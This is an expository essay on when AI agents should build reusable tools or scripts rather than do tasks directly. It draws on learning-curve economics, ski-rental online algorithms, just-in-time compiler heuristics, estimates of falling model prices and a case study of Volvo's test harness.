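A task that repeats exactly may not offer much to learn. According to Geanakoplos's *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Arrow concluded from the psychological literature that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. An agent might learn a lot from the first ten oddly formatted files and almost nothing from the next hundred ordinary ones.

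Experience can also fade. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found that the cost of producing L-1011 TriStar airliners did not simply fall as Lockheed built more of them. The data fitted a model in which experience depreciates over time. Only some of it carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next.

### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

Most AI agents keep information from a task only if they or their operators save it. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, distinguish short-term memory, which holds information from the current task, from long-term memory, which persists across sessions. An agent with only short-term memory can improve during a session but loses that improvement when the session ends.

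Suppose an agent that improves along Wright's curve renames 200 files in ten separate sessions of 20. The job takes about 205,000 tokens if the agent forgets everything between sessions, and about 101,000 if it keeps everything it has learned. Notes that preserved all the learning would be worth writing if making and rereading them took fewer than about 104,000 tokens. An agent that learns by doing also has to decide what to save, which is a smaller version of the original choice between doing and investing.

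Saving a skill also lets it outlast the agent's session. A person's skill is useless to an employer after the person retires, so Ben-Porath's model uses one end date for both. An agent's session may end tomorrow while other agents use its saved instructions for years, so writing them down may be worthwhile even in the session's last hour. An agent that considers only its own session would skip this step, much as a worker about to retire has no reason to train. However, cheaper models may soon make the saved skill less valuable, so a long horizon is not guaranteed.

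The greatest difference between people and AI agents is that copying an agent's stored skill costs almost nothing. If 1,000 people need a skill that takes $10,000 to learn, training them all costs $10 million. One AI agent can acquire it for $10,000 and pass it to 999 others. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models an AI agent's cost as a fixed training cost divided by n, plus a running cost. If n is the number of agents with the skill, the training cost in this example is $10 per agent. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that a single successful agent can also work in many jobs at once.

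The ability to copy an agent weakens the case for concentrating learning at the start of a career. One copy can learn while the others work, whereas a person can't study and work full time at once. The operator still pays for the extra computation but doesn't have to stop earning. Future use of a skill should also be totaled across all copies, so a thousand agents with one task left each offer as much opportunity to use it as one agent with a thousand tasks left.

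Easy copying also makes it harder to recover the investment. Becker points out that nobody can use a worker's skill without the worker's permission, while competitors may be able to use an invention freely if no patent or secrecy protects it. A skill stored in a file is more like an invention, because anyone with the file and a suitable model can use it. A firm that pays for a general AI skill therefore can't rely on the protection that gives human trainees a reason to pay for their own training.

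An agent earns no wage, so it can't pay for its own training by accepting a lower one. The cost falls on the developer that trains the model, the deployer that offers it in a product, or the user who requests the work. Suppose ten users each have 20 files to rename. Writing a script for only one of them would use more tokens than it saves. If the deployer divides the tokens for writing the script equally among all ten, each user's total falls from 40,000 tokens to 8,000. But if the deployer counts them all against the first user and then gives the script to everyone, that user's total rises by 22,000 tokens, while the other nine save 38,000 each.

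The developer may have the opposite incentive. If it charges by the token, the script cuts its sales for this job by 80%. It might still gain if lower costs attract more work or keep customers from leaving. The theory of specific training suggests that the parties should share the cost in line with the benefits. In Becker's account, employers and workers do this through the wage. Users and deployers would need another way, such as a discount for the user who pays first.

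Finally, Jiang and colleagues warn that changing a model's weights for new tasks can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities it already had. Ben-Porath's theory leaves out this risk because it treats skill as a single quantity that learning can only increase. The investment in training a model may therefore have to include testing for lost abilities and repairing them. Separate tools and stored instructions largely avoid this problem because an operator can change them without retraining the model.

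### Learning a skill or relying on a tool

Another way to avoid learning is to use a tool that already does the job. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, models what this does to a person's ability to work without it. Competence, u, is how well the person would perform if someone took the tool away. Reliance, x, is the fraction of steps the person passes to the tool. Competence changes according to

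du/dt = g × (1 − x) × (τ − u) − μ × x × u.

The first term is learning, at a rate g, from steps the person does unaided. The second is loss, at a rate μ, from steps the tool does. The ceiling τ is the tool's transparency, meaning how much of its working the person could reconstruct. Transparency is high for a map and low for satellite navigation.

Reliance follows its own equation:

dx/dt = b × a × σ × (1 − x) − (α × (1 − a) + ε) × x.

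Here a is the tool's availability, from 0 to 1, and b is how readily people adopt it. The term σ rises steeply from near 0 to near 1 as competence falls below a threshold, so people turn to the tool when they can't manage without it. The last term represents people giving up the tool, which they do faster when it is less available. The people in Krakauer's model don't plan ahead, unlike the workers in Ben-Porath's.

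With the baseline values and a fully transparent tool, one person can stay competent while another stays dependent on the same tool. When availability is 0.6, the competent person settles at a competence of 0.99 and uses the tool for about 1% of steps, while the dependent person settles at 0.19 and uses it for about 78%. People who start with no competence become dependent once availability exceeds about 0.38, but well-trained people remain competent up to about 0.87. Krakauer concludes that students should learn arithmetic before they use calculators, and programming before they use coding agents.

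The loss of unused skill is well documented. Krakauer cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. He rates the evidence for two stable states as only moderate and indirect, and no study has measured all his model's quantities together. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) similarly treats skill as a record of past unaided work, weighted toward recent work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when agents become cheaper than people, firms give them the routine work from which junior staff would have learned, including the skills needed to direct and check the agents. An agent's break-even count doesn't include this lost learning.

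The model applies poorly to the agents themselves. While an agent's weights and stored skills stay fixed, it neither learns from working without tools nor loses ability by using them, so g and μ are both zero. It could lose ability if its developer later retrained it mostly on records of work done by tools, but tool use alone would not cause this.

Whether to learn the skill or rely on the tool then depends on cost and risk, which Krakauer treats in a separate model of a population. In one illustrative example, learning the skill costs 7.2 units in total, while relying on the tool costs 1.6 if it works and 18 if it fails. Someone who cares only about average cost should learn the skill if the tool fails more than 34% of the time. With the aversion to large losses that Krakauer assumes, the threshold falls to 0.017%, or about one failure in 5,700 uses.

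A company whose agents do many small, unrelated tasks can average out occasional failures, so the higher threshold may suit it better. But if thousands of copies of an agent depend on the same outside service, one fault can stop them all. The company may have good reason to pay for its own capability, even if the service rarely fails.

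## Deciding when future demand is unknown

An agent can use the break-even count only if it knows roughly how many tasks are coming, and often it doesn't. For example, a user may send one badly named file, then another the next day, without saying whether more will follow. The agent might write a script after the first file and never use it again, or never write one and end up renaming thousands of files by hand. Computer scientists study this choice as the ski-rental problem, and their rules limit how much effort an agent can waste, however many tasks arrive.

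### Renting or buying skis

A skier who doesn't know how many days she will ski can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $B. In hindsight, the best choice is to rent throughout if she skis fewer than B days, and to buy on the first day if she skis more. The lowest possible cost in dollars is the number of days she skis or B, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for B, and she doesn't know how many days she will ski. She decides to rent for B − 1 days and buy on day B. If she stops before day B, she has only rented, which was the best choice. If she skis for B days or more, she pays B − 1 in rent and B for the skis, a total of 2B − 1, when she could have paid B by buying on the first day. *Ski Rental* (Kesselheim, 2020) uses this argument to show that she never pays more than 2 − 1/B times the lowest possible cost. If skis cost 10, she pays at most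 19 instead of 10.

This is the rule's competitive ratio, the worst-case ratio of its cost without knowledge of the future to the cost of the best choice in hindsight. No other fixed rule has a lower one. Singla (2022) points out in *Online Algorithms* that every fixed rule is defined by the number of days, T, that the skier rents before buying. In the worst case, she never skis again after the day she buys, so she has paid T + B for T + 1 days of skiing.

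Suppose a skier rents for T days at 1 a day, then buys skis for B on day T + 1, which turns out to be her last day of skiing. If T + 1 is less than B, she should have rented throughout, and the ratio of what she paid to the least she could have paid is 1 + (B − 1)/(T + 1), which is more than 2 − 1/B. If T + 1 is more than B, she has paid more than 2B − 1 when B would have been enough. With skis at 10, buying on day 5 costs her 14 instead of 5, or 2.8 times the minimum, and buying on day 20 costs her 29 instead of 10. If she never buys, the ratio has no upper limit.

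### Choosing the day at random

The worst case requires the skiing to end on exactly the day she buys. If she picks that day at random, the coincidence becomes unlikely. In 1990, Karlin, Manasse and colleagues, in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems*, worked out the best probabilities while studying how processors share data. In ski-rental terms, the probability of buying on day d, for each day from 1 to B, should be proportional to (1 − 1/B)^(B − d), so later days are more likely. With skis at 10, the skier has a 6% chance of buying on day 1 and a 15% chance of buying on day 10. Her average cost is then the same multiple of the best possible cost for every length of season:

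1 / (1 − (1 − 1/B)^B).

This is 1.54 when B is 10. As B grows, it approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, where e is about 2.718.

*Hardness* (Singla, 2022) proves that no random rule can do better. Suppose the season has a 1/B chance of ending after each day of skiing. On any day she skis, the skier can expect B days of skiing, counting that day, so renting to the end costs B on average, the same as buying. Every rule therefore costs B on average. Someone who knew the length of each season would pay only B × (1 − (1 − 1/B)^B) on average, which is 6.5 when B is 10. A rule with a ratio below 10/6.5 for every possible season would have to cost less than 10 on average, so no such rule exists.

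The lower ratio is an average over the random draws. If the skier buys on day 1 and never skis again, she has paid ten times what she needed to. The lower ratio also no longer holds if someone can see her choices and end the season in response. Karlin and colleagues show that no rule then guarantees a ratio below about 2. Randomising therefore suits an agent with many small, unrelated streams of work better than one deciding on a single large investment.

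### A spending rule for agents

For an agent, the rent is the extra cost of doing a task directly instead of with a tool, c₀ − c₁, and the purchase price is the setup cost, F. Under the skier's rule, the agent does tasks directly until the extra cost adds up to F, then builds the tool. By then it has spent about F more than it would have spent doing the same tasks with the tool, and it spends F again on building. It would have spent the running cost c₁ on every task even if it had built the tool at the start, so its total stays below twice the best possible.

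In the file-renaming example, each file costs 1,900 tokens more by hand than with the script, which takes 60,000 tokens to write. After 31 files the extra cost is 58,900 tokens, and one more would take it past 60,000. The agent therefore writes the script when the 32nd file arrives. If the stream ends there, the agent has chosen the worst possible moment, but if it continues, the script soon proves useful:

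| Files in total | All by hand | Script at the start | Script at the 32nd file | Ratio to best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40,000 | 62,000 | 40,000 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 64,000 | 63,200 | 122,100 | 1.93 |
| 200 | 400,000 | 80,000 | 138,900 | 1.74 |
| 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 260,000 | 318,900 | 1.23 |

Because the agent didn't know how many files there would be, it uses 58,900 more tokens than the best choice would have. Once it has written the script, this difference stays the same however many files follow.

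The agent also has to estimate the setup cost before building. If the estimate is twice the true figure, the agent builds too late, and if it is half, too early. Either error raises the worst possible ratio from about 2 to about 3. A rough estimate is therefore good enough for a reasonable limit, but an error of a factor of ten raises the ratio to 11.

An agent that forgets its past work can waste more tokens than one that estimates poorly. Suppose 200 files arrive in ten sessions of 20. If the agent starts each session with no record of the others, it never reaches the threshold for investing and uses 400,000 tokens. With a running total kept across sessions, it would use 138,900. Copies of an agent that work on the same kind of task need a shared total for the same reason.

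### Using a forecast

Agents often have some evidence about future demand, such as a user's remark that there is "a whole folder of these". The simplest way to use a forecast is to trust it completely, building at once if it exceeds the break-even count and otherwise never building. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) shows that a skier who trusts her forecast this way never pays more than the lowest possible cost plus one day's rent for each day the forecast is off. Small errors therefore do little harm, but if the forecast is five days and she skis for 1,000, she rents for all 1,000.

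In their solution, the forecast affects when the skier buys but never rules out buying. She chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is B days or more, she buys after skiing for about λ × B days. If the forecast is lower, she waits until about B/λ days.

If a high forecast is right, she pays at most λ × B in rent and B for the skis, which is 1 + λ times the best possible cost. If a low forecast is right, she never buys and pays no more than necessary. If a high forecast is wrong, she may stop skiing as soon as she buys, having paid λ × B + B when renting throughout would have cost λ × B. If a low forecast is wrong, she may pay B/λ in rent and B for the skis when buying at the start would have cost B. In each of these worst cases, she pays 1 + 1/λ times the best possible cost. With λ at 0.5, she pays at most 1.5 times the best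 possible cost if the forecast is right and 3 times if it is wrong. With λ at 0.1, these limits are 1.1 and 11.

An agent using λ = 0.5 in the file example would write the script at the 16th file after a high forecast and at the 64th after a low one. These are its costs in tokens:

| Forecast | Actual files | Trusting the forecast fully | Using λ = 0.5 | Ignoring the forecast | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
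| 200 | 200 | 80,000 | 108,500 | 138,900 | 80,000 |
| 200 | 16 | 61,600 | 90,100 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 200 | 1 | 60,100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 400,000 | 199,700 | 138,900 | 80,000 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 379,700 | 318,900 | 260,000 |

In the second row, the cautious agent does worse than the trusting one because it works by hand for a while and then writes the script anyway. But it avoids the extreme losses in the third and fifth rows.

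Choosing the purchase day at random also improves this trade-off. For the same worst-case ratio of 3, the limit when the forecast is right falls from 1.5 to about 1.22. Kumar and colleagues also simulated seasons of 1 to 400 days, with skis that cost 100. Even the non-random rule with λ = 0.5 beat the best random rule that ignores forecasts, as long as the forecast's typical error (its standard deviation) stayed below 200 days. This was an easy test, because buying at once was the right choice in about three-quarters of the seasons.

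Later work covers other kinds of forecast and choice. *Optimal Algorithms for Ski Rental with Soft Machine-Learned Predictions* (2019) uses a forecast of the probability that the season will last no more than B days, which is closer to what many prediction systems produce. *Online Algorithms for Multi-shop Ski Rental with Machine Learned Advice* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2020) combines several forecasts and lets the skier choose among shops with different rental and purchase prices. An agent that can build a tool or subscribe to one of several services faces a similar choice.

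The amount of compute an agent needs may also vary, from one machine today to ten tomorrow. Kumar and colleagues treat each unit of demand as a separate ski-rental problem, one for the first machine in use, one for the second, and so on. A company that needs three machines on most days and ten on a few would soon buy three and keep renting the other seven when it needs them.

An agent can also base its forecast on earlier streams of work. Karlin and colleagues noticed that programs differed greatly in how they used shared data, but each program was very consistent. They proved that if the lengths of successive streams follow a fixed probability distribution, following the best single threshold for that distribution uses at most about 1.58 times the minimum possible resources on average. An agent doesn't know the distribution at first, but it can learn it from experience.

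They also give a very simple version that looks only at the previous stream. If that stream was longer than the break-even point, the agent buys almost at once this time. Otherwise it follows the usual rule. A wasted early purchase costs about B, but it can only happen after a long stream, for which even the best choice cost B. Over many streams, the total cost therefore stays within three times the best possible, even if the pattern changes. An agent could record the length of each client's last stream, and write a script straight away for a client who always sends hundreds of files.

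### How just-in-time compilers decide

Programmers have built rules like these into software for decades. Karlin and colleagues discuss a process that must wait for a resource another process is using. It can keep checking, which uses processor time, or go to sleep, which takes a fixed amount of processor time because the system must later restart it. A process that checks for as long as a restart would take, then goes to sleep if it is still waiting, never uses more than twice the minimum possible processor time.

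Virtual machines, the programs that run software written in languages such as Java, are a closer parallel to building a tool. A virtual machine can interpret a piece of code, translating it afresh each time it runs, or take time at the start to compile it into fast machine instructions. According to *A Survey of Adaptive Optimization in Virtual Machines* (Arnold, Fink and colleagues, 2003), the first commercial Java virtual machines compiled all code just before it first ran, hence the name "just-in-time compiler". This wastes effort on code that runs only once. Most programs spend most of their time in a small part of their code, so later systems started with interpretation or quick, basic compilation and kept the slower, more thorough compiler for the parts that ran often.

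For a long time, engineers set the thresholds by trial and error. Hansen built the first automatic system of this kind, for the Fortran language, and complained in his 1974 thesis that progress required "a more theoretical basis" for choosing them. Plezbert and Cytron later proposed a rule called "Crossover", which Arnold and colleagues point out is the same as the ski-rental rule.

Jalapeño, an IBM research system later renamed Jikes RVM, replaced hand-set thresholds with a comparison of costs and benefits. It regularly samples which methods (named blocks of code) are running. For each busy method, it estimates the future running time at the current level of optimisation, Tᵢ, and at each higher level, Tⱼ. It also estimates the time needed to compile at that level, Cⱼ, from the size of the method. It recompiles if

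Cⱼ + Tⱼ < Tᵢ,

and picks the level with the lowest total.

The system can't know how much longer a program will run, so it assumes that the program will run for as long again as it already has. *System and method for adaptively optimizing program execution*, a patent by Arnold, Fink and colleagues, explains that after 5 seconds the system expects another 5, and after two hours another two. It makes the same assumption about each method. In the Jikes RVM code, this is called the "key assumption".

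Suppose compiling a method takes 0.3 seconds and makes it run three times as fast. After the method has run for 0.45 seconds, the system predicts that it will run for another 0.45 seconds at its current speed. Compiling would take 0.3 seconds and cut the remaining running time to 0.15 seconds, for the same total, so compiling is worthwhile from then on. After compiling, the system divides the method's past running time by three, to 0.15 seconds, as if it had always run at the new speed. If a further 1.5 seconds of compilation would make the method five times as fast as it was originally, that becomes worthwhile once the adjusted total, including later running time, passes 3.75 seconds.

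With only one level of compilation, this is the ski-rental rule. If the future will be as long as the past, compiling now would save as much time as the system has already lost by not compiling. The system therefore compiles when the accumulated loss reaches the time compiling takes. The same reasoning applies to an agent that has renamed 32 files and assumes it will get 32 more. Even if this assumption is badly wrong, the total time is at most twice the minimum possible. The simple proof of this limit covers only a single investment, not a series of upgrades.

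*Adaptive optimization in the Jalapeño JVM* reports that the system's sampling method added little overhead and could improve performance both at startup and later on. The guide to Jikes RVM's *Adaptive Optimization System* says later work cut the overhead by a factor of about a hundred, which let the designers remove a filter that had kept less busy methods out of the decision rule. They came to believe the system worked best when it stayed close to the basic cost-benefit model. A different design, described in *Cross-Input Learning and Discriminative Prediction in Evolvable Virtual Machines*, learns from earlier runs which optimisations suit a program's input, and checks how reliable its predictions have been before acting on them.

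Deciding whether to compile code is easier than deciding whether an agent should write a script. Compiler designers can measure in advance how long compilation takes and how much faster the result usually runs, and compiled code should do the same thing as the original. An agent's script may fail or make new mistakes, so it is harder to predict how much work the script will take to set up and how much it will save.

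### When to wait for evidence

The ski-rental rule assumes nothing about demand, so it can't fail because of a wrong assumption about demand. If the agent does know something about demand, the best plan may be quite different. Kesselheim considers a skier who knows the length of her stay and has the same chance of wanting to ski each day, whatever she did the day before. Her best plan is to buy on the first day she skis if enough days remain, and otherwise never to buy. If skis cost as much as 10 days of rental and the chance is 50%, she should buy if more than 18 further days remain. She should never rent first and buy later, because she learns nothing new about the coming days by renting and has fewer days left to use the skis.

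Waiting is valuable when the first tasks reveal something about the rest. Suppose a stream will contain either 10 files or 200, with equal probability, and the agent will know which as soon as it has finished 10. If it writes the script at the start, it uses 61,000 tokens in the short case and 80,000 in the long one, or 70,500 on average. If it does the first 10 by hand and writes the script only if more arrive, it uses 20,000 or 99,000, an average of 59,500. Waiting saves 11,000 tokens on average. The *AllocBench* benchmark tests whether language models wait for evidence in this way.

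An agent can sometimes get the evidence without waiting, for example by asking the user how many files there are. If it knew at the start which case it was in, it would use 50,000 tokens on average. Asking therefore saves tokens, even compared with waiting, if it uses fewer than 9,500, and it usually uses far fewer.

Waiting is a mistake when the tool saves many tokens compared with the number needed to build it. A script that took 1,500 tokens to write would save at least that many on the first file. Even with the 60,000-token script in the last example, waiting makes sense only if the chance of a short stream is more than about 32%, because waiting saves 41,000 tokens if the stream is short but loses 19,000 if it is long.

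Waiting can also be pointless when the number of tasks has a low limit. If the user says there will be no more than 50 files, an agent following the ski-rental rule would write the script at the 32nd file, using 60,000 tokens to save at most 36,100 on the 19 or fewer files left to rename. Writing the script at that point can save more tokens than it uses only if the limit is at least 63 files. With a limit of 50, the agent should write the script at the start or not at all, depending on how likely it is that most of the files will arrive.

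The number of tokens needed to write the script may also change while the agent waits. If a better model is likely to reduce that number, there is more reason to wait. But waiting can also increase it, for example if the script has to allow for every name the agent has already chosen by hand. Suppose each file renamed by hand adds 500 tokens to the original 60,000. If the agent waits until the extra tokens it has used by renaming by hand match the number the script currently needs, it will rename 43 files first and, in the worst case, use 2.6 times as many tokens as necessary. If it instead acts when those extra tokens are about to reach the original 60,000, it will write the script at the 32nd file, and the worst case falls to about 2.2 times.

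## When better models make the investment obsolete

The direct cost of a task also falls when someone releases a cheaper model that does it equally well. A tool built today then saves less every month, and may never save as much as it cost to build. Economists call this loss of value obsolescence. The agent can therefore consider waiting, instead of building the tool or working directly now.

### A ceiling on what a tool can save

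Suppose direct work costs S a year at today's prices, and this cost falls at a continuous rate g. After t years, the work costs S × e^(−gt) a year. A tool that costs nothing to run saves the whole amount, which over T years adds up to

(S / g) × (1 − e^(−gT)).

However long the tool lasts, this never exceeds S/g. If the setup cost F is higher than S/g, the tool can't pay for itself.

Suppose a tool costs $1,000 to build and direct costs fall tenfold each year, so g is about 2.3. An agent that spends $150 a month on the work shouldn't build the tool, because it can save at most about $780. If prices stayed constant, the tool would pay for itself in seven months. At $200 a month, the tool takes almost 17 months to pay for itself and never gains the agent more than $42. At $500 a month, it pays for itself in two and a half months and can save up to about $2,600 before subtracting the cost of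 building it.

Dividing both sides of F < S/g by S gives a quick test. The payback time at today's prices, F/S, must be shorter than 1/g, which is 5.2 months if prices fall tenfold each year.

If the amount of work grows at a rate h, the ceiling rises to S/(g − h). An agent that now spends $150 a month, but whose workload doubles every year, could save up to $1,120 and should build the tool. If the work grows as fast as its price falls, the savings have no ceiling.

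Costs can also fall in a single jump. Suppose a new model will make the tool worthless, and it has the same chance of appearing in any month, with an average wait of a year. The expected savings are one year's worth, or $1,800 at $150 a month. That is well above the setup cost, but the model has a 43% chance of appearing before the tool has paid for itself.

### How fast prices are falling

Published estimates of g differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen an average of 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) highlights a case where the cost fell about 80-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored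 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, at about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The rate depended on the level of performance, and on GPQA Diamond it was 31-fold for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Their figures are lower than many earlier ones partly because they count the full cost of running a benchmark, and a newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens. They had only 21 data points for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that resembles agents' work more closely than an exam does, and the result was compatible with no fall in price.

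Part of the decline comes from better algorithms. To isolate this part, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can run, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found a fall of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75 for this figure and criticises it for relying on two benchmarks and a small group of open models. Hardware improves more slowly. The performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines algorithmic and hardware gains and expects the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year.

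Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports a much slower decline. Zhu's index tracks the capability-adjusted list price per token of all the models on sale. It fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but didn't fall in the last six months. The list prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. The rest of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, and half of it came in two months. Zhu found no clear fall in the cost per completed task, but had data for only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

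These rates give very different answers for an agent that spends $150 a month:

| What falls | Fall per year | Longest payback time at today's prices | Most a tool can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given score (Roodman) | 13-fold | 4.7 months | $700 |
| Cost of a given score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 7.5 to 5.2 months | $1,120 to $780 |
| Computing cost of a fixed workload (*From AGI to ASI*) | 4-fold | 8.7 months | $1,300 |
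| List price per token, adjusted for capability (Zhu) | 40% | 23.5 months | $3,530 |
| List price of the same model (Zhu) | 7% | 14 years | $25,700 |

The $1,000 tool is worth building if costs fall less than about sixfold a year, a rate within Gundlach and colleagues' range. An agent should use the rate at which its own costs will fall, which depends on how its operator chooses models. The last row of the table applies to an operator that never changes models. An operator that always moves to the strongest model may see its costs rise, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model grew 3- to 18-fold a year. Only an operator that needs a fixed level of quality and keeps switching to the cheapest model that provides it can get the steepest falls.

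The decline in inference cost may also slow. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates the decline at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, but notes that models below a certain size may never be good general agents. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the cost of doing real work may be falling more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. If the decline slows, a tool can save more than S/g.

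### The cost of keeping a tool working

Most tools cost money to run. If upkeep is a fixed amount, the agent should retire the tool once doing the work directly costs no more than the upkeep. If direct work starts at $500 a month and becomes ten times cheaper each year, while upkeep stays at $50 a month, this happens after one year. By then the tool has saved about $1,750 before subtracting the setup cost, about a third less than the $2,600 that a free-to-run tool could eventually save.

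*Build or Adopt?*, the study of harnesses for testing car touchscreens, shows how much upkeep can matter. Volvo Group built its own harness because no capable general-purpose one existed at the time. The harness repeats a fixed loop in which it captures the screen, has the model choose one action, checks that the action is valid and carries it out. The researchers compared it with Claude Code and OpenCode, two general-purpose harnesses that let the model decide how to proceed. All three used the same tools for reading and operating the screen.

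On 66 tasks based on Volvo's step-by-step tests, every combination of harness and model succeeded in 55 to 61% of runs. On 40 open-ended tasks in Google Maps, the general-purpose harnesses succeeded 9 to 28 percentage points more often than the custom one running the same model, mainly because they recovered better from mistakes.

In production, Volvo's custom harness cost 13 cents per test in model calls, compared with 92 cents to $4.97 for the general-purpose ones. But it also took half of a full-time engineer's working hours, spread across four developers, while the study puts the figure for a general-purpose harness at a tenth. At 60 tests a night, switching to a general-purpose harness would cut the total monthly cost by 3 to 66%. On these figures, the custom harness would become cheaper than Claude Code at a little over 60 tests a night, and cheaper than the cheapest OpenCode setup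 at about 400. A tenfold fall in model prices would raise both thresholds tenfold.

New models required changes to the prompts in Volvo's harness, though the harness itself had not deteriorated. After one update, the harness began to misjudge whether media was playing and failed tests it had previously passed. Staff also wanted features outside the original design, such as tests involving several devices, and other companies had begun to maintain similar software for everyone. The researchers recommend treating a custom harness as "a depreciating asset" and keeping the tools, instructions and test cases separate from it, so that a team can replace the harness without losing them.

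The savings may be smaller than they look. Repeated runs gave inconsistent results on 5 to 9% of Volvo's tests with the general-purpose harnesses, compared with 2 to 3% with the custom one. The monthly totals leave out the time testers must spend investigating failures by hand. Volvo also hadn't yet released the new setup to its testers, so the upkeep estimate isn't based on long use.

Tools that depend on someone else's website also need upkeep because the site can change. A stored script finds each button or field by its label or position on the page, so it may stop or collect the wrong data if the site's owner changes these. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes a script once and ordinary software then runs it. Chundru estimates that collecting five facts from each of 500 profiles would cost $150 with an agent that consults a model at every step,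 $15 if the agent reuses most of its earlier processing, and less than 10 cents with the script.

Chundru's scripts stop when they can't find an element, when a pop-up or something similar interrupts them, or when the data they collect has the wrong form. Chundru proposes that a model then look at the changed page and correct only the broken step. Scripts that find elements by meaningful labels should need fewer repairs than those that find them by position, such as the third item in a list. Chundru states that major redesigns happen only once or twice a year, but offers no measurements and acknowledges the need for long-term studies.

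On model costs alone, the frequency of changes hardly matters. A new script costs at most about 9 cents, and the cheaper of the two agents costs 3 cents per profile, so a script pays for itself if it lasts for four profiles. Human time matters much more, because a person must approve each script before it runs. If approval takes $10 of someone's time, the script has to last for 337 profiles.

If nobody can repair the tool, the rate of such changes is added to g, much as the decay rate is added to the interest rate in Ben-Porath's model of human capital. If direct costs fall tenfold a year and an average of two changes a year break the tool, a tool that replaces $500 of work a month has expected total savings of at most about $1,400.

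### Waiting for better technology

In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out how long a researcher should wait before buying a computer for a long calculation. They assumed that the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law. Suppose the calculation would take N months on today's computer. After a wait of s months, the researcher can buy one that needs only N × e^(−s/c) months, where c is 18 / ln 2, or about 26. The total time is

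s + N × e^(−s/c).

Another month of waiting is worthwhile if it shortens the calculation by more than a month. The best delay is therefore the point at which (N/c) × e^(−s/c) equals 1, which gives

s = c × ln(N / c).

If the calculation would take less than 26 months when started today, the researcher should start at once. Otherwise, they should wait until it would take 26 months. For a calculation that would take 41.2 months today, the best delay is 12 months, and the researcher finishes about three months sooner than by starting at once. For one that would take 120 months, the best delay is 40 months, which cuts the total time, including the delay, to 66 months.

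Kennedy made a similar calculation for interstellar travel in 2006. If ships keep getting faster, a later crew may overtake one that leaves too early, so the best departure date minimises the total time spent waiting and travelling. Both calculations assume that progress will continue. *Simulations* (2012), which applies the argument to computer simulations, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail.

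Gottbrath and colleagues also assume that the researcher buys one computer and keeps it until the calculation is done. An agent that rents computing power can start now, save its progress and move to faster machines as they appear. If the researcher could do this at a constant monthly cost, the 41.2-month calculation would take less than 25 months, compared with 38 months, including the wait, if they bought a computer after the best delay. Delaying the start to finish sooner therefore makes sense mainly for commitments that are hard to change halfway, such as buying hardware or training a model.

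Waiting can also save money. If a job costs C today, its cost falls at a rate g and each year of delay costs w, the best delay is

s = ln(g × C / w) / g,

or zero if w is more than g × C. Suppose a $1,000 job gets ten times cheaper every year and delay costs $50 a month. The agent should wait seven months, by which time the job costs about $260 and the delay has cost $350. If delay costs $500 a month, it should start at once.

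### Cheaper tools and longer-lasting ones

Better models also make tools cheaper to build. He and colleagues argue that as models become cheaper and more capable, specialised software will be worth building in more cases. But a lower setup cost doesn't make a tool worth building if direct costs fall just as fast. If both fall tenfold a year, a $1,000 tool will cost $100 next year, but the most it can save in total, starting from $150 a month today, will have fallen from $780 to $78. So if the workload stays constant, a tool that isn't worth building today never will be.

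Building a tool is more worthwhile if setup costs fall faster than direct costs. If setup costs fall thirtyfold a year while direct costs fall tenfold, the agent should work directly for seven months and then build the tool for about $140. This brings its total cost to $715, compared with $780 if it never builds. Setup costs can fall abruptly when a cheap model first becomes good enough to build the tool. In Chundru's early trials, some very cheap models failed too often to be useful, but another wrote a working script for 0.2 cents, compared with 9 cents for Claude Opus 4.6.

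Building a tool also becomes more attractive if it saves something other than model use. The agents in He et al. write software that saves processor time, which is getting cheaper much more slowly than a given level of AI performance. If the computing a dollar buys grows by 49% a year, a tool that now saves $150 of processor time a month will save at most about $4,500 in total.

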